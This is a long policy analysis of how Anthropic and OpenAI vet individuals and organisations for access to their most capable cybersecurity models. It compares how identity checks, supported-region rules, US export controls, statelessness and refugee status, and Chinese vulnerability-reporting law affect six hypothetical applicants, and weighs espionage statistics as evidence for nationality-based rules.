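Newer releases have left Blue members further behind. In late November, OpenAI offered them fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but kept its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals therefore have to choose between the newest models and those that refuse less. Before the first Astra release, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

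### Applying to Anthropic as an individual

To apply for Defense Access during her month in Germany, the Indian researcher with permanent residence in Britain would first need a paid account. Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms both allow the use of Claude only in line with its Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries and territories where it offers the service. In early 2025 Anthropic sold its Pro plan only to people physically in a supported location, and it required a phone number from a supported location to log in. These rules would be a problem for a British citizen living in Shanghai but not for her in Germany.

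Next she opens Anthropic's verification website and chooses to apply as an individual. Persona, a contractor, checks her identity document and may compare it with a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the document must be a physical original issued by a government. The company accepts documents from "most countries", but the page does not name the exceptions. She could show either her Indian passport or her British driving licence, so the issuing country that Anthropic sees may not be her country of citizenship.

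She then describes her security work. Anthropic recommends links that its reviewers can check independently, such as a public bug bounty profile, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These requirements could be awkward for researchers who publish under a pseudonym, as many bug bounty hunters do, or whose best findings are confidential.

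Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. If Anthropic approves the researcher, she can use Claude to confirm that the image-handling flaw is real and report it. The approval also covers her own bug bounty research. Testing a paying client's system needs a separate approval, for which Anthropic asks for the name and title of a company officer, which a freelancer without a company may be unable to provide.

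A researcher who passes an identity check can still lose access because of where she opened her account. Anthropic lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons it may ban someone following an identity check. A programmer who opened an account in Shanghai and later moved to Berlin could lose it, even though she now lives in a supported country. She could appeal, but she would have to explain where she used to live, even though the company had already approved her documents.

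### Applying to OpenAI as an individual

Before a researcher can start the identity check, OpenAI requires an eligible paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that the account holder is present. A passkey stored on a phone does not count, and two models of key from one manufacturer are ineligible. OpenAI moved the deadline for existing individual members to comply from September to 1 October.

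Requiring a physical security key is sensible. Anyone who steals an approved account gets all the access its owner gained through vetting, and a key makes that theft much harder. But the order of the steps means an applicant may pay for a plan and a key before she learns whether OpenAI will accept her documents.

OpenAI ties its identity check to country more clearly than Anthropic does. Its general rules for these checks, *API Organization Verification*, require a physical document from a supported country or territory. OpenAI publishes a list of places where it supports its API, the service through which software developers use its models. The list includes Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and most of Africa, but not China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba or Venezuela. OpenAI says only that Daybreak does not cover every region, so it may be available in fewer places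 than the API.

For someone whose only document is a passport, a rule about which country issued the document works much like a nationality rule. An Iranian living in Germany with only her Iranian passport would presumably fail the check. But OpenAI also accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which governments issue to foreigners, so she could show a German residence permit instead. The page also requires the document to come from "your country's government", which could mean her country of citizenship or the country where she lives. The second reading fits better with accepting residence permits.

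OpenAI may also run "compliance or risk screening" on businesses. This would ordinarily include a check against sanctions lists, because US law bars American companies from dealing with the people and firms on them. Neither company describes such a check for individuals, although both have a legal reason to make one. An innocent applicant who shares a name with someone on a list could be refused and never find out why.

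| Where country can enter | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the user or account | Supported locations only | Supported countries only, and possibly fewer for Daybreak |
| Issuer of the identity document | "Most countries" | Supported countries; residence permits accepted |
| Sanctions screening | Not described | Not described for individuals |
| Other eligibility checks | No current list of reasons for refusal | Not disclosed to the applicant |

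The current programme pages, identity rules and Anthropic's terms of service contain no citizenship requirement. This is good evidence of the companies' stated policies but weaker evidence of how they decide applications, because an unpublished nationality rule would be hard to detect from outside. OpenAI will not explain a refusal, so an applicant cannot tell whether it was based on her document, location, account history or something else.

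### OpenAI's verification error in August

In August 2026, some individual members suddenly lost access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It called this "our error" and apologised. Members who received an email could reapply under the current requirements, but OpenAI did not promise to restore their access.

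OpenAI did not describe the fault or say how many people it affected. The explanation suggests that the system had approved accounts without checking them properly, although the company did not say so. According to its help page at the time, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals for anyone who failed verification. By November it allowed another attempt if the verification process offered one.

Users have complained on OpenAI's community forum about losing or being refused access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user writes that he lost access after more than a month in the programme, reapplied as instructed and was found ineligible. Support staff reportedly told him that they could neither change the result nor restore his earlier access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user writes that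 he passed the document check but was still told that his identity could not be verified or his account was ineligible.

These anecdotes come from people with a reason to complain, and they don't show how often verification fails or whether country played any part. The second anecdote is consistent with OpenAI's statement that identity verification is only one part of eligibility. Using a single error message is a weakness because applicants can't tell whether they have a problem they can fix, such as a blurred photograph, or are from an excluded region and would waste their time trying again.

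### Why independent researchers stay in the lowest tier

Anthropic does not directly explain why individuals can get only Defense Access, but its conditions for the higher tiers suggest that it relies on organisations to supervise their users. For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it uses company accounts and devices, restricts outgoing network traffic and carries out background checks. For in-house teams, someone with authority over the systems must also approve each test in advance. A person working alone has no employer to check their background or notice if they start attacking someone else's server.

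Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model themselves, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a finished result, such as a patch. Anthropic has therefore built Mythos into security products whose users never give it instructions. These products help a company check its own code but do little for independent researchers, who usually examine other people's software and need to follow up each odd result with another question.

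Organisational controls are a reasonable requirement for access to a tool that writes exploits, but they are an imperfect guide to the person using it. A new employee at a large testing firm may have no track record, while a freelancer who has spent ten years reporting flaws responsibly cannot use that record to qualify for a higher level of access.

A security testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with any one of four kinds of evidence:

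- recent credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known vulnerabilities;
- authority to assign CVE numbers to new flaws;
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams;
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST, Britain's CHECK scheme or approval as an assessor under the US government's FedRAMP programme.

Evidence for Red Team Access must be in the applicant firm's name. If the researcher finds a serious flaw and receives the CVE credit herself, she cannot use that credit to get access. If she registers a company and the same discovery is credited to the company, the credit can be enough evidence for that part of the application. She would also need a business account and the required security controls, and Anthropic does not guarantee approval.

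A smaller firm without any of these four proofs has a harder route, which requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A freelancer qualifying this way would have to find a certified partner and perhaps wait a year.

These conditions don't mention nationality, but they are easier to meet in some countries than in others. A freelancer in Manchester has many accredited British firms that might hire her and add her to an approved team. An equally good freelancer in Kathmandu is likely to find far fewer, and a certificate costs a larger share of a Nepali income. CHECK and FedRAMP also grew out of the needs of the British and American governments. Anthropic has not published approvals by country, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown. The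 disadvantage would be smaller if a strong personal record of disclosures counted towards Red Team Access.

### Companies with owners in unsupported regions

In September 2025 Anthropic banned companies that are subject to control from places where it does not offer its products, wherever those companies operate. The ban covers any entity more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Chinese groups had been using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. The Decoder cited a Financial Times report on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that help their owners get around controls.

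The main reason Anthropic gave was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that what the staff want makes little difference. It also feared that these companies would build applications for hostile militaries, or use distillation to train competing models on Claude's answers.

The compulsion argument concerns the employer, so the rule does not depend on employees' nationality. A Swedish engineer at a Swedish carmaker loses access if a Chinese group buys most of the company, while a Chinese citizen who protects a German hospital's computers keeps it. For an AI company worried about orders from Beijing, this is a better rule than one based on passports, because a Chinese-owned employer has to give its staff's work to its owners and the German hospital has no Chinese owners.

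In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in the AI industry, called the ban the first formal, public one of its kind by a major American AI company. The ban is open to several objections. Democratic governments can also compel companies to hand over data, so Anthropic is in effect judging which governments would misuse it. Ownership can be hard to trace through a chain of holding companies, and an investor with 45 per cent of the shares may have as much control as one with 55. US rules on classified contracts let a foreign-owned company continue if it puts safeguards between the owner and the work, but Anthropic announced no similar option for a subsidiary that could prove its independence.

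The ban may also limit Chinese use of Claude more than it limits Chinese capability. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that the absence of American products had spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. A subsidiary that loses access to Claude can use one of those models instead.

Anthropic's caution extends beyond customers in unfriendly countries. In early October 2026 it said it was more careful with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the tools might be passed on or repurposed. As written, that included American defence contractors. By contrast, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counts defence and law enforcement organisations among the programme's users.

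### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

Until the autumn, the most capable Claude models went mainly to organisations that Anthropic had selected. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the first group on 7 April. Its 11 launch partners all have their headquarters in the United States. They are seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor to Mythos 5.

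Anthropic said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target around the world. That criterion alone could produce a largely American list, since a flaw in Windows, Chrome or the iPhone affects people in almost every country. It did not favour small maintainers, though they could ask for access through a separate programme for open-source software.

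Other organisations then spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June, a week before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says an attack on these organisations' code could be catastrophic. For most, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were in industries the first group had barely covered, such as water, power and healthcare.

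Anthropic did not name the countries. A TechCrunch report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of them, based on a source who spoke to the Financial Times, and describes them as friendly to the United States. They include Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as well as India and Switzerland, which belong to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

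Anthropic consulted the US government, existing partners and open-source maintainers for several weeks before the June expansion. It did not list good relations with Washington as a condition, but every country in the report has them. Potential harm cannot fully explain this pattern, since an attack on a large Chinese or Russian software supplier could also affect more than 100 million people. However, the supported-regions rule would have excluded those suppliers anyway.

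The expansion still covered only a small part of the need Anthropic described. The company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. It could not select that many members one by one, which helps explain why it moved to tiers that people could apply for.

Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access in October and did not need new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews every new application for that tier "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target time for a decision. Every applicant, even one that runs critical infrastructure, must show that it has permission to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfer networks, and explain which tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access.

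The published conditions do not explain what US officials check or whether they can veto an applicant. The officials could look at the organisation's owners, its location or the nationalities of the 25 people who would use the model. A German electricity company can prepare the technical evidence, but it cannot know whether having an Indian engineer on its testing team will count against it.

OpenAI's clearest published preference for American organisations is in its subsidies. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training and support to organisations with limited security budgets, which it hoped they would use within six months. The intended recipients included water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI started with the United States and planned to extend the scheme to "partner countries" within weeks, but its announcement did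 not name them.

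## Stateless researchers and refugees, with six applicants compared

Most of the rules described so far depend on a person's citizenship. Some people have none, and others are citizens of a state they had to flee.

### Statelessness and refugee status

The 1954 *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons* defines a stateless person as someone "not considered as a national by any State under the operation of its law". Someone who has never left the country where she was born can therefore be stateless, if its government does not count her as a national. The Convention excludes people who receive help from UN agencies other than UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. In practice, these are mainly Palestinians under the care of UNRWA.

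UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) estimates that 4.5 million people were stateless at the end of 2025. The estimate uses data from 100 countries, but some countries with known stateless populations report nothing, so the agency thinks the true number is likely to be much higher. UNHCR records the age and sex of many stateless people but not their occupations, so its data can't show how many are vulnerability researchers. The number is probably small, since 46 per cent of those whose age is known are children and 1.2 million of the 4.5 million are Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh.

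About seven in ten stateless people live in Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire, Thailand or Myanmar. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* lists all four countries as supported, so for most stateless people, documents are a more likely obstacle to an account than location.

Refugees are a much larger group, at 41.6 million people, and most of them have a nationality. A Syrian who fled to Berlin is normally still a Syrian citizen. The two groups overlap. About 1.6 million stateless people are also displaced, most of them Rohingya, but some of those are still inside Myanmar and so are not refugees.

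When vetting asks for citizenship, a stateless applicant has none to give, while a refugee has to name the state she fled. The usual worry about foreigners, that another state may call on their loyalty, is hard to apply to either. No state can claim a stateless person's loyalty as its citizen, and a refugee may have good reason to reject such a claim. This doesn't make either of them trustworthy, and a hostile government can still threaten relatives who stayed behind.

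### Which documents the AI companies accept

Countries that have joined the 1954 Convention must give identity papers to any stateless person on their territory who has no valid travel document. They must also give travel documents to those staying lawfully, unless compelling reasons of national security or public order prevent it. A similar 1951 treaty provides travel documents for refugees. These "Convention travel documents" work much like passports but do not make the holder a citizen of the issuing country. The United States has not joined the 1954 Convention.

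A stateless person or refugee may also have a residence permit, a work permit or a driving licence. OpenAI and Anthropic publish general rules for identity checks, which cover some of these documents:

| Document | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Convention travel document | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Residence permit | Accepted | Not mentioned |
| US employment authorisation card | Accepted | Not mentioned |
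| Driving licence | Accepted | Accepted |
| Temporary paper identity document | Not accepted | Not accepted |

The Dutch government issues Convention travel documents with a photograph, so they seem to meet Anthropic's general conditions. But Anthropic lists only "common examples" and does not say whether Persona, the contractor that checks the documents, can process this one. OpenAI accepts passports but does not say whether a non-citizen's travel document counts as one.

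A driving licence is the safest choice because both companies list it. A Dutch licence does not show nationality, so a stateless researcher in Utrecht could pass the identity check without either company learning that she is stateless. If she doesn't drive, she would have to use her residence permit, which should be enough for OpenAI but may not be for Anthropic.

Asylum-seekers, almost nine million of whom were waiting for a decision at the end of 2025, may be worse off. Some countries give them only a temporary paper certificate, and someone with no other identity document would probably fail both checks. Anthropic invites people who cannot verify themselves to contact it, while OpenAI's staff cannot override a result.

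### Export rules for a person with no nationality

The commercial export rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. This works well enough for a stateless person with permanent residence in the Netherlands, because an American firm can treat her as Dutch when it checks whether she needs a licence.

Without permanent residence anywhere, she has no obvious country. The closest guidance is an archived set of answers about the 2006 notice on deemed exports, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security advises employers to request an advisory opinion when nobody can determine a person's latest citizenship or residence. Officials then weigh her ties to each country, as they do in other unclear cases. The answer does not mention stateless people and seems to be meant for people whose country is uncertain rather than those who have none. The test could still give a sensible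 result, but an employer in a hurry might hire someone else instead of asking.

The phrase "most recent country of citizenship" causes trouble for people who have lost a nationality. Read literally, it assigns a former citizen of Iran to that country even if its government has stripped her of her citizenship. Under Article 8 of the 1954 Convention, members must not take exceptional measures against stateless people solely because of a former nationality. The Convention does not bind the United States, and a licence requirement might not count as an exceptional measure anyway.

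"Permanent residency" is also poorly defined. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) discusses four comments about deemed exports, which focused on how hard it is to tell whether someone is a permanent resident of a foreign country. Two commenters wanted the agency to use "legal residency" instead or to set criteria. The agency agreed that the comments had merit but found the problem too complex to settle in that rule. Its 2024 guidelines for licence applications still use the term without defining it, so it is unclear whether a renewable five-year permit is enough.

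This uncertainty can affect a stateless researcher at a Dutch company. If the company shows her controlled American source code and she does not count as a Dutch resident, US law may treat this as a "deemed reexport" to another country. Unless an exception applies, the company might then need an American licence even though the code never leaves the building.

Applying for a licence is also awkward because BIS requires a copy of the person's valid passport, with its number and place of issue, and gives no alternative for someone who cannot get one. An official might accept a Convention travel document, but BIS doesn't guarantee this in its guidelines and warns that missing information will cause delays.

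### Why asylum in the United States changes the answer

Once the United States has granted a researcher asylum, her employer no longer has to work out which country she belongs to, because according to BIS she counts as a US person if she meets the conditions in immigration law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (reproduced on CustomsMobile, a trade law website) likewise excludes such "protected individuals" from its definition of a foreign person. An asylum-holder from Syria is therefore in the same position as a stateless one.

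An engineer may need a licence to see a piece of source code one day and not the next, because an official has approved her asylum claim. The government has at least examined her past by then, but an asylum decision mainly concerns the danger she would face at home, not whether she would protect an employer's technology.

Asylum elsewhere does not bring the same benefit. A Syrian refugee in Germany with only a temporary permit still counts as Syrian under the export rules. The other main route to protected status is resettlement in the United States as a refugee, but the country took in 11,500 people through resettlement and sponsorship in 2025, 89 per cent fewer than the year before.

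### Six applicants under six rules

The table applies the rules to six people with clean records who test software for a living. "Discretionary" means someone decides each case, and "unknown" means the answer is not in the published rules.

The Limited Access Authorization (LAA) column assumes that an American contractor and a government agency both want the applicant, since nobody can apply alone. The Five Eyes column is based on a hypothetical rule that admits only citizens of the five countries. The June order column gives each person's legal position under the letter of 12 June, although Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The last two columns cover Daybreak Blue and Defense Access, the tiers open to individuals.

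| Applicant | US clearance | LAA | Five Eyes-only rule | June 2026 order | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared British tester in London | Barred: not a US citizen | Discretionary: information must be releasable to Britain | Allowed: British citizen | Barred: foreign person | Discretionary: can use British documents | Discretionary: can use British documents |
| Indian bug hunter in Bengaluru | Barred: not a US citizen | Discretionary: information must be releasable to India | Barred: Indian citizen | Barred: foreign person | Discretionary: can use Indian documents | Discretionary: can probably use Indian documents |
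| Iranian permanent resident of Germany | Barred: not a US citizen | Barred unless waived: release to Iran | Barred: Iranian citizen | Barred: foreign person | Discretionary: can use a German residence permit | Discretionary with a German driving licence; otherwise unknown |
| Chinese engineer on a US work visa | Barred: not a US citizen | Barred unless waived: release to China | Barred: Chinese citizen | Barred: foreign person | Discretionary: can use a US driving licence | Discretionary: can use a US driving licence |
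| Stateless resident of the Netherlands | Barred: not a US citizen | Unknown: no country for the release test | Barred: no Five Eyes citizenship | Barred: foreign person | Discretionary: can use a Dutch residence permit | Discretionary with a Dutch driving licence; otherwise unknown |
| Syrian granted asylum in the United States | Barred: not a US citizen | Discretionary: information must be releasable to Syria | Barred: Syrian citizen | Allowed: protected individual | Discretionary: can use a US employment authorisation card | Discretionary with a US driving licence; otherwise unknown |

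The LAA results for the Iranian and the Chinese engineer rest partly on a judgement about policy. No rule names their countries, but American officials are very unlikely to approve the release of secrets to Iran or China, so either applicant would need a waiver from the head of an agency. Syria is harder to predict because the Assad government fell in December 2024. Either way, the test would make the Syrian's access depend on relations between the United States and the country she fled.

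Only the Briton and the Syrian are clearly allowed under any of the rules, and the two rules that admit them give opposite results. A Five Eyes-only rule would admit the Briton because of his passport, regardless of his clearance. The June order barred him despite his clearance but did not bar the Syrian.

She might not have realised this at the time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the order as covering any "foreign national", which in ordinary English includes a Syrian citizen. But Mayer Brown describes the letter as covering any "foreign person", and Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that the letter relied on the 2018 Act. The Act's exemption for people with asylum should therefore have applied to her.

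The Chinese engineer's result for Mythos 5 could have changed on 26 June if she worked for one of the approved organisations, because the second letter also covered their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes that letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the final withdrawal of the controls also covered deemed exports, so any employer could then give her access without a licence.

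Because she lives in Germany, the Iranian counts as German for most commercial export licensing and has a residence document that OpenAI accepts in place of a passport from an unsupported country. Her residence doesn't help her under the LAA, which goes by citizenship, or under the June order, which covered Germans too. The Treasury Department has separate sanctions rules on Iran, and a cautious company might reject her rather than work out whether they apply to an Iranian who has settled in Germany.

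The two company columns look the most generous because neither company has a published rule that excludes any of the six applicants. But the Iranian could meet every stated condition and still have a much lower chance than the Briton.

### Choosing a country for someone who has none

The June order was easy to apply to the stateless researcher because it covered everyone who was not a US person. Rules that treat countries differently are harder to apply to her. An official handling her LAA application could justify treating her as Dutch, refusing her because she has no nationality, or asking for a waiver.

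Article 12 of the 1954 Convention solves a similar problem in family law. A stateless person's personal status, including her rights in marriage, depends on the law of the country where she is domiciled or, if she has no domicile, where she lives. American agencies could use the same default for export licences and release decisions without joining the Convention. They would also have to accept a travel document in place of a passport.

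The change would not give stateless people any special advantage, even though a stateless person could improve her position by moving to a friendlier country. The export rules already let an Iranian citizen do that by becoming a permanent resident of Germany.

Checking her past is more difficult, because she has no government of her own to supply police records or confirm her identity. Article 25 of the Convention partly solves this by requiring the country where she lives to provide the documents that a foreigner would normally get from home. Those documents can't account for years she spent somewhere with no reliable records. But if a researcher grew up in Utrecht, Dutch schools, employers and police would hold most of what an investigator needs. Nearly two-thirds of the stateless people in UNHCR's figures are not displaced, and many have probably spent their whole lives in one country.

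## Whether nationality predicts misuse

A company that turns away an Iranian in Germany and admits a Briton in London assumes that nationality helps to predict how each will use a security tool. Good evidence supports part of that assumption, because some governments can force people within their reach to hand over what they find. The evidence that citizens are safer for other reasons is weaker, and much of it comes from counts of known spies.

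### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued regulations on software vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products, or products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish proof-of-concept code, and they may not publish details of an unpatched flaw without coordinating with the product's owner and the ministry. A legal guide, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), describes the 48-hour reporting requirement as current law.

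Accounts differ on whether China requires independent researchers to report the vulnerabilities they find. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that researchers as well as companies must submit everything they discover. But the law firm Garrigues lists the duty among the obligations of suppliers, and HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* notes that Article 6 only "encourages" individuals to report. The difference may matter little in practice, because once a researcher tells a company that does business in China, the company has two days to tell the ministry.

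The ministry then shares the report with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team. CNCERT/CC runs a database that gives partner organisations access to the reports. These partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor that investigators have linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

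The Ministry of State Security also has its own database. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 security companies supply it with at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. They conclude that the ministry "almost certainly" considers these flaws for use in attacks. This is a reasonable inference from who receives the reports and how the bureau has behaved in the past.

It is harder to show that the 2021 rule has led to more attacks. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days, and called the rule a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that early fears had probably come true. Cary and Del Rosso agree that the increase is consistent with that view, but point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

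China was collecting flaws in other ways before the rule. In 2017 the police ministry stopped security experts from travelling to foreign hacking contests, and Chinese researchers later competed at home in the Tianfu Cup. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chats in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from that contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a fellow at the Atlantic Council who studied the leak, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

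A company can be penalized for reporting a flaw to the wrong people first. In late 2021, an Alibaba engineer reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in very many programs, to the volunteers who maintain it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry directly and promptly, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). The legal basis for the suspension remains unclear.

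These facts are the best reason to look beyond an applicant's character. An honest researcher in Shanghai could use an AI model to find a flaw in hospital software and report it to the manufacturer, and an intelligence service could learn of it before a patch exists. She would have done nothing wrong, so even a thorough review of her past would not reveal the risk.

### Microsoft's limits on early warnings

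Microsoft faced this problem in its Active Protections Program, which shares details of flaws with other security companies. The programme typically warns members two weeks before a patch comes out, so that they can prepare protections for their customers. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*.

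In July 2025, hackers attacked many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and Microsoft investigated whether someone in its early-warning programme had leaked the details. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that the company had since limited access for members in countries that legally require them to report flaws to the government, including China.

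About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme, according to Windows Central. Microsoft stopped giving them proof-of-concept code and now sends them a general written description at the same time as the patch. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) describes the link between the attacks and the programme as a belief that Microsoft had not proved.

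The new limit makes sense even if no member leaked anything. If the 48-hour rule covers such warnings, a Chinese member that obeyed it could alert its government to a flaw about 12 days before the patch arrived. A promise to Microsoft to keep the warning secret would then conflict with the member's duty under Chinese law.

Like Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, Microsoft's test depends on the employer and not on which passports its engineers hold.

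### Where a researcher lives and which passport she holds

The Strategist describes the 2021 rule as covering any flaw that someone discovers within China. The rule therefore applies to an Indian programmer working for a company in Shanghai, but mostly not to a Chinese citizen working for a hospital in Texas. If she reports a flaw to a manufacturer that sells in China, the manufacturer may have to tell the ministry, but that would also be true if an American colleague reported it.

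Other Chinese laws give more support to a rule based on nationality. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens as well as organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and it makes no exception for citizens abroad. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* treats the law as part of the same system as the reporting rule. Chinese officials can also pressure someone overseas by threatening her parents or refusing to renew her passport.

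The Chinese government's power over people varies from person to person. It can punish an employer in Shanghai directly, but its hold over a Chinese citizen in Texas depends on whether she has family in China, owns property there or plans to go back. A Canadian citizen with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Vancouver. American officials already consider such ties when they ask their own citizens about relatives abroad, and a substantive contacts test similarly screens foreigners by their ties to certain countries.

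North Korea is an exception because the nationality of its IT workers abroad is a better guide than where they live to whether they are acting under compulsion. The government sends them to China and Russia, supervises them there and takes most of their pay. Very few states have that much control over citizens abroad.

Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to serve customers in mainland China, and Anthropic also excludes companies with majority owners there. If either company also banned Chinese citizens, nearly everyone newly affected would be someone who had left the mainland. The argument that the Chinese government can compel its citizens to help it is weakest for these people.

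### Counting known spies

Citizenship might still be a sign of loyalty, which is one of the likely reasons for the American clearance rule. The commission that in 1985 recommended limiting clearances to citizens also called for research on personnel security, and the Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, the following year. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the centre's database of 209 Americans involved in espionage or related crimes, compiled mainly from press reports, books and other open sources. The database includes a few people who were never convicted, for example because they fled or died first.

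| When they began | Citizens by birth | Naturalised citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 53 | 15 |
| 1980–1989 | 62 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 44 | 23 |

About three-quarters of the people in the database were born in the United States, so citizenship by birth does not guarantee trustworthiness. But the database leaves out foreigners, so it cannot show whether citizens are safer than foreigners. Americans would dominate a list of people who betrayed classified information even if they were more trustworthy than foreigners, because only people with access to a secret can betray it and the United States gives clearances only to citizens.

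The table also contains some evidence that foreign ties matter. Naturalised citizens made up 34 per cent of the most recent group, far more than their share of all American citizens. Divided loyalty was a motive for 17 of the 23 naturalised citizens, compared with 13 of the 44 citizens by birth. The numbers are small, and Herbig does not compare them with the number of naturalised citizens who had access to secrets and kept them. Still, they are a reason to ask about someone's ties, though not to rely on citizenship, since all 23 were citizens.

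*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) does include foreigners. Nowrasteh is an immigration researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours immigration. He used court cases, government lists and news reports to identify 1,485 people who spied or committed related crimes on American soil from 1990 to 2019. For each country of birth, he divided an estimate of how many people from that country had been in the United States by the number who had committed these crimes. More than half of the cases involved illegal arms exports, so he also gave figures without them.

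| Place of birth | All cases | Yearly chance | Without arms-export cases | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| Any other country | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |

People born abroad were thus about six times as likely as people born in the United States to be identified as spies, or about five times as likely if the arms cases are excluded. This is the best statistical evidence for a nationality rule and should not be dismissed, but it has several weaknesses.

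The figures classify people by birthplace, regardless of their citizenship or how long they had lived in the United States. Mozaffar Khazaee, who tried to send Iran documents about the engines of American fighter jets, was a US citizen born in Iran. Nowrasteh's table counts him as foreign-born, but a citizens-only rule would not have excluded him. Such a rule would also not have excluded the people born in the United States who spied for China, who were 65 of the 276 people who did so.

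Nowrasteh's definition of spying is deliberately broad. It includes 281 people who illegally exported arms to Mexico, most of them probably for drug cartels, and people who lied to investigators during an espionage inquiry. Excluding the arms cases partly corrects for this, and the gap between the two groups remains large.

The most serious weakness is that the figures count only spies the authorities identified. Nowrasteh warns that investigators find spies where they look for them, and that the government may quietly expel or ignore spies from friendly countries. The Justice Department began a campaign against Chinese espionage in 2018. Andrew Chongseh Kim's law review article *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* estimates that as many as one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may be innocent, compared with 11 per cent of defendants with Western names. He accepts that people of Asian descent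 may also commit some of these crimes more often, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

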